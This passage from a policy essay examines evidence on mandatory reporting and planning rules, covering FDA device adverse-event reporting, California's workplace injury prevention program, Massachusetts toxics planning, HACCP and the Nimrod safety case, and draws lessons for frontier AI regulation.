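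The Court dismissed these claims because Congress had left enforcement of the device rules to the federal government. The FDA could punish fraud itself, and might have good reasons to be lenient in a particular case. The Court also worried that companies afraid of juries in 50 states would send the FDA "a deluge of information" that it did not want.

Together the two barriers allow only a narrow set of claims. The patient must complain of conduct that broke a federal rule, but the claim must rest on a duty that state law imposes independently. A missing report can support such a claim only if a state's ordinary duty to warn people about dangerous products can include telling a federal agency.

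### From the report to the doctor

Even then, the patient has to show that a report would have made a difference. Courts have been most receptive to the argument that, if the manufacturer had reported an injury, the FDA would have posted the report in its public database, MAUDE, and a doctor would have learned of the problem there or in a medical journal and chosen another treatment.

Davis, writing for the Fifth Circuit, let Hughes's claim proceed on this theory. She had evidence that physicians and writers of journal articles relied on the reports to compare devices, and she argued that her doctor would not have recommended this one if the true number of burns had been public. Davis left the trial court to decide whether she could prove that. He rejected as "entirely speculative" a shorter causal chain, in which the FDA would have acted on the reports and perhaps taken the device off the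 market. He also left open whether Mississippi would treat the missing reports as negligence per se. The trial judge had rejected that theory, partly on the ground that the regulations were "administrative", the label also used in *Talley*.

In *Stengel*, all eleven judges on the Ninth Circuit panel agreed the claim could proceed. Fletcher relied on an Arizona principle that a manufacturer can warn people through a third party if there is "reasonable assurance" that the information will reach those who need it. Watford added that the Stengels would eventually have to prove that the information would have reached Stengel's doctors in time to prevent his injuries. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2014 (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event Reporting Process*, 2014).

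A California appeals court went further in a suit brought by John Coleman. In April 2009 his surgeon used Infuse, a Medtronic product that makes bone grow, in a type of spinal surgery the FDA had not approved it for. Bone grew around Coleman's nerves. He alleged that Medtronic had failed to report bad outcomes in earlier patients. Plaintiffs in another Infuse suit, *Bell et al v. Medtronic, Inc et al*, alleged that by April 2008 the company had reported 262 of an estimated 50,000 to 250,000 adverse events.

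Kriegler (2014), in *Coleman v. Medtronic, Inc.*, held that the duty to warn includes reporting to the FDA if that is the only available way to warn doctors and consumers. He also let Coleman argue negligence per se under section 669 of the Evidence Code. He reasoned that the device regulations exist to limit the risks of Class III devices, and Coleman had received one. The second ruling is hard to reconcile with *Talley*'s statement that a duty to file a report sets no standard of care.

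Another California appeals court recognised a duty to warn the FDA in *Mize v. Mentor* in 2020. Faegre Drinker's *California's Parallel State Law Duty to Report Adverse Events* (2020), a law firm's commentary, argues that precedent does not support this duty. In 2022, Connecticut's highest court accepted a claim over unreported adverse events in *Glover v. Bausch & Lomb Inc*, a suit about an artificial lens.

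The Arizona Supreme Court, which has the last word on Arizona law, rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading of it. Raymond Conklin alleged that a different model of SynchroMed pump gave him too much of a drug after hip surgery in 2013 and injured him permanently. Pelander, writing for a unanimous court, reasoned that a manufacturer has no reasonable assurance that a report to the FDA will reach the patient or the doctor. The FDA may publish a report but does not have to, and when it does, it only uploads the report to a database that doctors have to search. Arizona lets manufacturers warn patients through doctors and other health-care providers, but the FDA is neither. Pelander concluded that only federal law required the reports, so *Buckman* barred the claim.

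Pelander was right that the database is passive. But he decided that Arizona law contains no duty to report to the FDA, not that reports never reach doctors. Watford's approach to whether reports reach doctors seems better. Some doctors learn from them and others surely don't, so each patient should have to prove what her own doctor would have known.

The four-step chain also leaves out the agency's ability to act on reports, which is the main reason for sending them. Davis was probably right that one patient cannot prove what the FDA would have done, and device approval raised the same difficulty. But across everyone who might receive a device, a few hundred reports of burns must make it more likely that somebody investigates.

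### How late the reports are

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The reports covered 88,448 devices from 3,028 manufacturers. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

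According to BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, about 71% of reports arrived within the 30-day deadline, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. Most of the late reports therefore missed the deadline by more than 150 days.

The other 15% had missing or invalid dates. The press release's opening figure of more than 1.2 million late reports is misleading because it includes these reports, some of which may have been on time. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes the total more accurately. About 600,000 reports were late by the manufacturers' own dates, including 1,004 about deaths.

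Reports about the riskiest devices were late most often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about Class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% for Class I, the least risky. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. The problem therefore looks fixable, since the FDA could prevent about half of the late reports by getting three companies to report on time.

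In this study, a late report will look on time if the company misstates when it learned of the event. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why reports were late or whether the delays hurt anyone. They also could not count reports that manufacturers never filed, which was the problem in Stengel's case.

### What makes a report useful

Nearly two thirds of the reports in the study were about malfunctions, and only 0.3% were about deaths. A duty that covered only deaths and injuries would have missed most of them, including reports of faults that someone caught in time. The maker of the HydroThermAblator effectively raised the reporting threshold itself by sorting leaks according to how badly they burned the patient, even though leaks that cause mild and severe burns may have the same cause. Anyone drafting an incident rule has to decide whether to cover near misses, as California's legislators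 had to for AI in SB 53.

Deadlines matter because a device stays in use while the agency waits for the report. A thirty-day deadline is short enough to help most later patients. A report that arrives after six months can still teach the agency about a device, but many more people may have received the device by then. The five-day rule for urgent events is a sensible addition, although the manufacturer often has to judge whether an event is urgent.

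The drawback of a low threshold is the number of reports it produces. The FDA received about 3,600 manufacturer reports a day during the study period. The agency states in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that it reviews all of them, but outsiders have little way of judging how thoroughly. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) reports Everhart's suggestion that journalists ask FDA staff, anonymously if necessary, how their workload has changed.

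The FDA warns that nobody can tell from the reports alone how common a problem is, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how often people use each device. It also warns against using the reports to compare devices. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 study, covers four systems for treating the heart. One system had 140 reports of deaths and another had 4. The first may be more dangerous, or doctors may have used it on many more patients.

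The FDA can still use reports to decide where to look for problems. Everhart and colleagues write that the database often informs the agency's safety actions. This is probably the best general evidence that reporting protects patients, but it is much weaker than a count of injuries prevented. An editorial published with their study argued for active surveillance, in which researchers look for problems in data from routine care instead of waiting for manufacturers to report them.

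The recipient must also be able and willing to act on what it learns. By Conklin's account, the FDA had already written to Medtronic about unreported events before his injury in 2013. It had also issued two recalls over pumps that released drugs unintentionally or stopped releasing them. The agency probably wouldn't have learned much from more reports, although they might have led it to do more. The FDA never withdrew the pump's approval, and Medtronic was still selling it when Pelander wrote his opinion in 2018.

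## California's workplace injury rule and its written programs

Device makers must both investigate and report failures, and the studies of the FDA's database do not separate the effects of the two duties. California's main rule on workplace injuries makes a comparison possible. Since 1991 it has required every employer in the state to write an injury prevention program, look for hazards, correct them, train workers and investigate injuries. Inspectors can cite an employer for the missing document alone or for neglecting one of the other duties, so researchers can compare what happened to injuries after each kind of citation.

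### One rule with two kinds of duty

The legislature passed the underlying law, Senate Bill 198, in 1989. Small businesses apparently needed help complying, since *Evaluation of a Worksite Injury and Illness Prevention Program* assesses REACH OUT, a training course meant to provide that help.

*Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, on San Francisco's city website, lists eight elements of the rule: responsibility, compliance, communication, hazard assessment, accident investigation, hazard correction, training and recordkeeping. In a bakery, this means a named manager is in charge of safety, someone checks for dangers such as an unguarded dough mixer, and the owner has a guard fitted. New staff learn how to use the mixer, and if anyone gets hurt, the owner finds out why. The bakery must also put all these procedures in writing. The rule is a form of management-based regulation because the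 owner decides what counts as a hazard and how to fix it.

The written program does badly on the working questions because it requires only writing. An employer can fill in a model program, like the one San Francisco offers, without looking at the mixer. The other duties do well. For example, an employer has to physically fit a guard, an inspector can see if it is missing or loose, and a baker who reaches into an unguarded mixer may lose a hand.

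The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, must evaluate an employer's program at every inspection and can fine the employer for any breach. According to the California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025), an evaluation means checking that the document contains the required elements, interviewing a sample of employees and considering how well the program works in practice. An inspector who only reads the document checks just the part of the rule that protects people least.

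### The RAND evaluation

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule in January 2012. John Mendeloff and four colleagues matched Cal/OSHA's inspection records with three sources of data on individual employers: the injury reports that insurers send to the state; federal data on injury rates, mostly from workplaces with more than 40 employees; and the insurance ratings that raise a firm's premiums when its workers make more claims.

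RAND's evaluation left out farming, construction, retail, finance and real estate, according to a paper from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). Farming and construction are dangerous, and construction sites change from week to week. A duty to keep looking for hazards might therefore matter more there than in a factory, but RAND's results can't show whether it does.

Mendeloff described two comparisons to Insurance Journal (2012). If the rule works, employers who break it should have more injuries before the inspection and fewer after the citation makes them comply. Both predictions held for employers cited for a specific duty, such as training. RAND found no fall in injuries among employers cited only for the missing document.

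Inspectors cited employers for breaking the rule in about 25% of inspections, according to a RAND news release carried by Medical Xpress (*Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds*, 2012). In about 20% of inspections, the only breach of the rule was the missing document, and the fine averaged about $150. In about 5%, inspectors cited a specific duty, and injuries at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years, or about one injury a year for every 100 workers. Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large". The fall was large for those workplaces, but it followed only a small share of inspections.

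RAND found no sign that the rule had reduced workplace deaths in California compared with the rest of the country. Federal OSHA, the national workplace safety agency, credits California with a 19% fall in injuries and illnesses, beyond the national fall, over the rule's first five years, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Injuries and Illness*. The two findings are compatible because the first is about deaths and the second is mostly about injuries. But a statewide fall in recorded injuries could come from anything that changed in California during those years, including how many injuries people reported.

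RAND could detect no benefit to workers when employers were cited for having no written program. Many of these employers probably did write one afterward, since a cited employer is supposed to do so and inspectors who returned to workplaces they had already cited found far fewer breaches of the rule. The result is therefore the closest thing here to a direct test of whether paperwork protects workers.

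A small benefit could have gone undetected, though. Inspectors cited the missing document mostly at small workplaces, and a shop with ten workers can easily go a year without an injury even if it is unsafe. Some of these employers may also have already been training workers and fixing hazards without writing anything down, so a citation would have had less to improve.

### What an employer risks by having no program

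Around the time of the study, Cal/OSHA inspected fewer than 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, or roughly one in 80. The yearly chance of an inspection had fallen by almost half since 1991, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012). With a $150 fine and a one in 80 chance of inspection, an employer without a written program would pay an average of just under $2 a year in fines.

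RAND valued a prevented injury at $15,000 to $50,000. If carrying out the specific duties prevents one injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees, the gain is at least $15,000 a year, about 8,000 times the expected fine. The employer receives only part of that gain, because workers and insurers bear much of the cost of an injury, but even a tenth of it would be $1,500, about 800 times the expected fine.

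These odds are an average, and inspectors are much more likely to visit a workplace where an employee has complained or recently had an amputation. Even if the chance of a visit were one in five, the expected fine would be only $30.

Larger fines would not close the gap by themselves. The California State Auditor gives the current maximum fine as $25,000 for a serious violation and $158,727 for a willful one, in which the employer knowingly broke the rule. With one inspection every 80 years, these maximums average about $310 and $2,000 a year. Inspectors also rarely cite violations as willful. Occupational Health & Safety reports 31 such citations in more than 55,000 inspections.

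An employer who only compared costs would therefore largely ignore the fine. If citations for specific duties reduce injuries, they probably work another way. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) proposed that firms deal with problems one after another and that an inspection makes them focus more on safety. In their earlier work on manufacturing, inspections with penalties reduced injuries at smaller workplaces but not at those with more than 250 workers. That would make sense if large plants already employ someone to work on safety full-time.

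This explanation also fits the difference between the two kinds of citation. An owner cited for an unguarded mixer has to think about the mixer, but one cited for a missing document can take care of the paperwork in an afternoon at a desk.

### Whether the citations caused the fall

Cal/OSHA did not choose at random which workplaces to inspect or what to cite them for, so the fall in injuries may have other causes. Li and Singleton note that federal OSHA inspectors target high-risk industries and workplaces. Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School, quoted in *OSHA Inspections* (2012), says that a company with a bad year would usually do better the next year even without an inspection.

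An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more typical one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a warehouse averages five injuries a year but one year has eight by chance. The eighth injury prompts an inspection, the inspector finds that nobody has trained the forklift drivers, and the next year the warehouse has five injuries again. Injuries have fallen by more than a third, but they might have fallen as much without the inspection.

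RAND found that workplaces cited for specific duties had worse injury records before the inspection, while those cited only for the written program did not. Unusually bad records tend to improve on their own and ordinary ones tend to stay where they are, so regression to the mean could produce the contrast RAND found even if neither kind of citation reduced injuries.

To address this problem, Mendeloff and his colleagues excluded the year of the inspection from the federal data, since an accident that year might have both raised the injury rate and prompted the inspection. They also separately analysed inspections that followed accidents. These precautions remove much of the distortion from a single bad year, but less if a workplace had two or three bad years in a row.

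The two groups also differed in other ways. Inspectors usually cited the missing document on a first visit to a small workplace without a union. They cited specific duties more often at larger workplaces and after accidents. Larger employers have more money for repairs, and an employer whose worker has just been hurt has a strong reason to change even without a citation.

A RAND study in Pennsylvania has a similar weakness. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injuries fell no faster at firms that joined a state scheme for safety committees than at firms that stayed out. But among the firms that joined, injuries fell more at those that complied well. Perhaps committees prevent injuries only when firms run them properly, which would support the California result. But those firms may also be better managed in general, and their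 injuries might have fallen anyway.

The size of the fine may also explain the fall in injuries. Earlier studies of federal inspections in manufacturing had found that injuries fell by about 20% over two years, but only after inspections that ended in a fine. The 20% fall that RAND found in California looks like the same effect. If so, any inspection with a substantial penalty might have had this result, and the particular duties in the injury prevention rule may not have mattered much.

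### Evidence from random inspections

Random selection removes most of these doubts. Cal/OSHA chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection by lottery, and in 2012 David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study of the results in *Science*. They compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. They detected no loss of jobs.

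A bad year can't explain this result, because having one did not affect which workplaces were inspected. So Cal/OSHA's inspections prevent injuries, at least in dangerous industries. This makes RAND's finding more believable, though the effect is less than half the size of RAND's. Regression to the mean may explain part of the difference, but some of it may be genuine, because the 9.4% is an average over all inspections, including those in which the inspector found nothing wrong.

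The two studies are harder to reconcile on what makes inspections work. If only citations for specific duties reduced injuries, and inspectors issued them in 5% of inspections with a 20% fall in injuries each time, the average fall would be 1%. To produce a 9.4% fall, these citations would have to turn up in nearly half of all inspections. They may well be more common in high-hazard industries, but probably not that common, so most of the benefit must come from other parts of the inspection, such as the visit itself or citations under rules about particular machines.

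Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (2012) describes two randomized trials of inspections, one with a positive effect and one with none. In the trial with no effect, workplaces in the comparison group were much more likely to have had a recent inspection for some other reason, so the trial may have compared one group of inspected workplaces with another.

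Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a larger trial, by Levine, Johnson and Toffel, of a federal inspection program for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The inspections reduced serious injuries by about 9% over five years, which is close to the California figure.

None of these trials randomly assigned some inspectors to read the document and others to check the workplace. A trial that did would answer the question RAND raised, and it would be fairly cheap because the agency already sends inspectors.

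### How far inspectors look

Mendeloff advised Cal/OSHA that inspectors should "go beyond checking the paperwork" (Insurance Journal). According to the agency's own leaders, inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written program. Some of the employers cited only over the document may therefore also have been neglecting training and repairs, and others that neglected them may have avoided a citation because they had the document.

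Len Welsh, a former head of Cal/OSHA, agreed that a program does nothing if the employer will "stick it on a shelf". But he told Insurance Journal (2012) that whether inspectors should dig deeper when they find no document depends on resources. Time spent interviewing bakers leaves inspectors less time for other workplaces, and the random trials suggest that an ordinary visit already does some good.

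RAND also looked for evidence that thorough inspectors prevent more injuries, but mostly did not find it. Safety News Alert's *Study confirms safety inspections vary by inspector* reports that 37% of inspections on average ended without a violation, with a range from 17% for some inspectors to 61% for others. But the inspector's identity explained only about 3% of the variation in how injury rates changed afterwards. Neither having a worker accompany the inspector nor widening an inspection beyond the original complaint or accident made a detectable difference. More experienced inspectors did get better results, but RAND could not identify why.

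This is some evidence against the advice to look beyond the paperwork. It does not refute Mendeloff, because the study did not measure whether inspectors asked workers about the prevention program, but inspecting more widely did not by itself seem to help. Experienced inspectors may have a better sense of which hazards are worth finding, and an agency can't give a new inspector that sense by telling her to fill in more of a form.

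Shallow checks remain a problem. The California State Auditor examined 15 inspections that followed complaints between 2019 and 2024. In seven, the inspector cited no breach of the prevention rule, and the file lacked a complete evaluation of the employer's program. The file on one fatal accident contained the employer's written program but no sign that the inspector had assessed it. According to interview notes in the same file, it was "common practice" for employees to operate equipment unsafely. A few months later, another worker for the same employer died at a different site, and this time Cal/OSHA cited the employer under the rule.

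Some district managers answered that inspectors do evaluate programs but don't always write it down, and one called checklists a paperwork burden. They may be right that the evaluations happen, but the auditor couldn't confirm it from the files. Inspectors have the same difficulty with an employer who has no written program.

Many complaints never lead to a visit. In the year to June 2024, Cal/OSHA handled 82% of valid complaints by writing to the employer, who investigated and replied. The auditor found that the agency had closed 15 of 24 such cases without enough evidence that the employer had dealt with every hazard. In one case, someone complained of bird feces in the outdoor drinking water at a chicken ranch. The employer replied that it had found nothing wrong and enclosed two photographs of what appeared to be indoor water containers.

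Staff shortages explain some of this. Almost a third of Cal/OSHA's positions were vacant that year, and nearly all the managers the auditor interviewed said that with enough staff they would have inspected more workplaces and inspected them more thoroughly.

In April 2026 Cal/OSHA changed its policy on how inspectors should record whether a prevention program works in practice, partway through a training series for enforcement staff that ran from February to May. The California State Auditor rated its recommendation on this "fully implemented", but the rating covers the policy, not how well inspectors follow it. The auditor had also recommended regular audits of case files to check that inspectors analyze employers' programs in detail, with the first due by July 2026. That recommendation was still pending at the one-year review.

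## What mandatory planning achieved for toxic pollution and food safety

RAND found no benefit to workers when California's inspectors cited employers only for lacking a written safety program. Massachusetts requires a much more demanding document. Its factories must work out how they could use fewer toxic chemicals and write a plan, but they don't have to act on it. Even so, toxic releases fell more at plants under laws of this kind than at plants elsewhere. This is probably the best evidence that compulsory planning can reduce harm when firms choose their own precautions, as developers mostly do under the frontier AI laws.

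### What Massachusetts plants must do

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act became law in 1989. It covers companies in manufacturing and several other industries that have ten or more full-time workers and handle enough of a listed chemical. According to MassDEP, the state's environmental regulator, the usual threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical the company makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way, such as a cleaning solvent. For some chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, the threshold is as low as a tenth of a gram.

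The plant first has to measure its chemicals and waste for an annual report, which a senior manager must sign. The Massachusetts legislature's *Section 10* requires the report to state how much of each chemical the plant made, processed or used, how much left in its products and how much became byproduct. Byproduct means waste before any treatment, so a plant that installs a better filter will release less but report as much byproduct as before. To lower that figure, it has to create less waste.

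The company must then write a plan. Six months before the plan is due, the company must tell all its employees which chemicals and processes the plan will cover and ask them for ideas. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11* requires the company to evaluate technologies, procedures and training that could reduce the use of each chemical on each production line, and to judge whether they make technical and economic sense. The plan must also list the changes the plant will make, with a timetable and the expected costs and savings. MassDEP describes these changes as the methods, "if any", that the company intends to use, so a plant can comply by studying its options carefully and rejecting them all.

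A certified planner must then confirm that the plan meets the state's criteria. Planners qualify through exams or relevant education and experience, and the Massachusetts General Court lets some of them certify plans only for their own employer, which raises a question about their independence. The plan stays at the plant, where MassDEP can ask to see it, but the company files a summary that the public can read. MassDEP can fine a company that fails to report, plan or pay its annual fee.

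The act does only moderately well on the working questions. Measuring chemicals and evaluating alternatives involve much more than writing, and a planner can refuse to certify a careless evaluation. But the planning duty doesn't let the state order a plant to adopt a safer solvent, even one that the plant's own plan recommends. Skipping the plan also wouldn't make a plant pollute more. Based on these questions, one would expect the law to have achieved little.

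### What happened to releases

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, comparing those in states with these laws to those in states without them. She had repeated figures for the same plants, so she could compare changes in their releases as well as the amounts.

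Measuring the effect of planning laws required a comparison with states that had none, because reported releases were falling everywhere, by 37% nationally between 1988 and 1993. If releases dropped by 40% at plants in a state with a planning law and by 30% at similar plants elsewhere, only the extra ten percentage points could be due to the law.

Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less waste. In an earlier version of her study, which Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, plants under these laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. That figure is hard to judge without knowing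 how much the plants released to begin with, and a few very large plants can dominate such an average. Weight is also a crude measure of harm, because a plant that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild chemical with 1,000 pounds of a very poisonous one would count as having improved.

The study avoids the main weakness of the RAND evaluation. Cal/OSHA's inspectors often arrived after a bad year, whereas a planning law applies to every plant above the threshold, whatever its recent record. But the fourteen states did not adopt their laws at random, and the concern about pollution that led a state to pass one may well have led it to put pressure on its factories in other ways too.

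### Planning, publicity or outside help

Publicity is one rival explanation. A 1986 federal law requires plants to report their toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and managers may dislike seeing their plant near the top of a local newspaper's list. But plants in every state have to report, so the database alone can't explain a difference between states. Researchers also disagree about whether it reduces pollution. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) lists two studies that found strong evidence of an effect and two that found little or none. Publicity may still have helped the planning laws work, since a plant has more reason to look for ways to reduce its releases when they are public.

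Reported releases may also have fallen more than actual pollution did. Plants supply their own figures, and they can stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a threshold amount. Suppose a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent a year and releases 4,000 pounds of it. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, which is below the threshold, its recorded releases drop from 4,000 pounds to zero, although its actual releases fall by only about 120 pounds. Bennear examined whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals, and wrote a separate paper on how thresholds affect the Massachusetts data.

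Errors in the reports could make the planning laws look either more or less effective than they were. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. For example, a plant that has been underestimating its releases may report more once it has to measure them properly.

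Outside help is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall that Bennear found. Bui and Kapon studied six state measures to prevent pollution, none of them a duty to plan: technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that state programs reduced a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. Massachusetts has a planning law and also offers companies free, confidential visits from advisers. If other states with planning laws offered similar help, it may explain some of the fall.

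Bui and Kapon also found that the benefits of state programs spread to plants in other states, mainly within the same industry. If ideas from compulsory plans spread in the same way, plants in states without planning laws also improved because of them, and Bennear's comparison understates the effect. On balance, planning probably did reduce releases, but how much of the reduction it caused is uncertain.

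### Why a plan might change a factory

Acushnet, a Massachusetts manufacturer, used to spend $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, to clean oil off metal rings. CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical reaction* reports that the company switched to a water-based cleaner that was cheaper and worked just as well. Acushnet's director of environmental affairs said the company went further because of the act than it otherwise would have, though it was already committed to this kind of work.

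A company may need a law to make it save money because, as Coglianese and Nash explain, finding the savings is expensive. Suppose a study of cleaning methods costs $8,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a change worth $20,000. The expected gain is $5,000, so a sensible manager will not order the study. If the law requires the study, the company has to spend the $8,000 anyway, and the manager will make the change if the study finds one. The company loses $3,000 on average, but its neighbours may breathe less solvent.

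This would also explain why the Massachusetts plan seems to have worked better than California's written safety program. An employer can copy the California program from a template, but a factory may well learn something when it has to measure its solvent and work out what the alternatives would cost.

The same reasoning implies that a plan will mostly produce changes that pay for themselves. Coglianese and Nash report that many participants at a Harvard conference thought the largest environmental improvements need heavy investment or a different business strategy. The participants doubted that planning alone would bring these about, and suggested that governments would have to require particular technologies or strict results. Small firms may not have the staff to plan well. Planning also takes managers' time, and one participant guessed that the paperwork for a federal rule on preventing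 chemical accidents takes companies close to 100,000 hours a year.

Some changes plants make don't reduce pollution either. *The impact of pollution prevention* examines 334,000 source reduction projects at US facilities. The average project cut releases of the chemical it targeted by 9% to 16% in the first year, but better inventory control had no detectable effect. A factory could therefore carry out a plan made up entirely of inventory improvements and still release as much as before.

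### A temperature limit for a beef patty

The 1996 planning rule for US meat and poultry plants uses a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The government also issued HACCP rules for seafood in 1995 and juice in 2001. These rules go further than the Massachusetts act because they require a plant to act on its plan.

Raw beef can carry Salmonella. In a plant that makes cooked beef patties, for example, the oven may be the only step that kills it, which makes the oven a critical control point. The plant sets a limit of 160°F (71°C) at the centre of the patty, and a worker checks one patty every half hour. At 1:30 the thermometer reads 163°F, but at 2:00 it reads 154°F. The plant must hold every patty cooked since 1:30 and either cook them again or throw them away. It must also find out what is wrong with the oven. If the line makes 2,000 patties an hour, that means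 holding 1,000. If the worker checked only every four hours, the plant might have to find 8,000, some of them already on a truck.

The temperature log is both a record and part of the precaution, because without it nobody would know which patties to hold. It also makes an inspector's job easier. Coglianese and Lazer warn that regulators who require planning face some ambiguity over what counts as "good management". Whether a patty reached 160°F is much less ambiguous, and an inspector can measure the temperature herself.

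A limit doesn't help if the plant has chosen the wrong one or overlooked a hazard. A plant could keep to its 140°F limit and still make people ill. The juice rule deals with part of this problem by requiring a specific result. Producers may choose how to treat their juice, but the treatment must reduce the most resistant germ of concern by a factor of 100,000.

Coglianese and Crum rely on Minor and Parrett's 2017 study of the juice rule when they write that foodborne illness fell after HACCP. That rule requires both a plan and a result, so either requirement could explain a fall in illness. The meat rule, titled "Pathogen Reduction and HACCP Systems", also combined a duty to plan with limits on Salmonella. The seafood rule leaves more to the plant's own plan, so in principle it would be a better test of planning.

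Illness figures are a poor test of any of these rules. Most people who get food poisoning never learn which food caused it, and better laboratories can raise the number of known outbreaks even as fewer people get sick. A study that found no effect might therefore have missed a real one. The evidence from food is encouraging, but it is weaker than Bennear's on the narrower question of whether a duty to plan works without a required result.

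### Planning as a condition of membership

The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, makes its members follow a management scheme called Responsible Care. Coglianese and Nash (2006) report in *Management-Based Strategies* that the scheme requires managers of chemical plants to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their employees and explain the risks to people who live nearby. It does not prescribe any technology or level of performance. These written requirements are quite close to those of a planning law, but a company can avoid them by not joining the association.

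Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000) that the scheme's members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside it. They attributed this to opportunism. Because the association did not punish members who fell short, a company could benefit from the scheme's good name without doing the work. By the mid-2000s the association required outsiders to verify members' management systems.

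In two later studies, both published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants caused more toxic air pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. Both results could be right. An explosion wrecks the company's equipment and may kill its staff, so the company has good reasons to take accident planning seriously. It has less reason to cut routine emissions, because most of the harm falls on people outside the plant.

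Voluntary schemes can also look more effective than they are. In 1998 the EPA and the metal finishing industry set up the Strategic Goals Program, which about 300 firms joined. They could show that their environmental impact had fallen since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston, whose research Coglianese and Nash summarise, concluded that the program had achieved little, since many of the improvements came before it existed.

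### What the better results had in common

Outside checks seem to matter, especially when they check something measurable. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. In Boston, the EPA set a public goal for cleaning up the Charles River, and the water became much cleaner. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argued at the Harvard conference that this was largely because the goal led the agency to focus its inspections and enforcement on the river.

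The effect of requiring correction is harder to assess. Correction is central to HACCP, but the Massachusetts act does not require it, and Bennear still found larger falls in releases under laws of that type. Requiring correction may be unnecessary when the safer option is also cheaper. A survey of 3,200 factories by Richard Andrews and his colleagues fits this idea. Some factories had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Their managers reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at factories without such systems, but no significant difference in other areas. Using less energy and spilling less both save money. The managers were rating their own factories, though, so this is fairly weak evidence.

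There is much less reason to expect a plan to be enough when a precaution costs the firm money and mainly benefits other people, as delaying the release of a profitable AI model does.

### Why the gains may fade

Planners are likely to find the easiest savings in their first plan. Acushnet can stop using trichloroethylene for its metal rings only once, and two years later its planner has to look at the same machines again. A new law may also draw managers' attention to a problem for a while, as an inspection seems to do, until they turn to other problems. Coglianese and Crum mention regular updates as a way to prevent "risk management decay", but a planner with nothing new to study can just change the date on the old plan.

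The gap between states may also shrink gradually if plants in states without a planning requirement copy the best ideas from plants that have to plan. A researcher comparing the two groups would then see the effect of planning disappear, even though every plant was still cleaner than it would have been without the requirement.

Massachusetts already makes some allowance for diminishing returns. After one plan and two updates, a company may instead plan how to save energy, water or materials, or adopt an environmental management system. Massachusetts General Court's *Bill H.998* would go further by requiring plans no more than once every six years, or when a plant first uses a new toxic substance. Requiring a plan for a new substance makes sense, because it gives the planner something new to find. A fixed six-year interval is riskier, since a safer alternative could reach the market in the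 first year and the plant would have no duty to look for it until the sixth.

Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so they should run out of new hazards to find much more slowly than a factory that cleans metal rings. But they can copy last year's plan just as easily as the factory can.

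## The Nimrod aircraft's safety case and the hazard it missed

Between 2001 and 2005, Britain's Ministry of Defence and two contractors produced an elaborate safety analysis of the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, but got basic facts about the aircraft wrong. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a two-year inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent analysis would have prevented the accident.

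The analysis was a safety case, a form of argument that some AI developers now use for their models.

### What a safety case contains

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose the claim is that a fire in a certain compartment will not destroy the aircraft. The argument might be that fuel can't get in, that nothing inside is hot enough to light it, and that an extinguisher would put out any fire that did start. Each step needs its own evidence, such as leak records, temperatures measured in flight, and confirmation that the compartment has an extinguisher.

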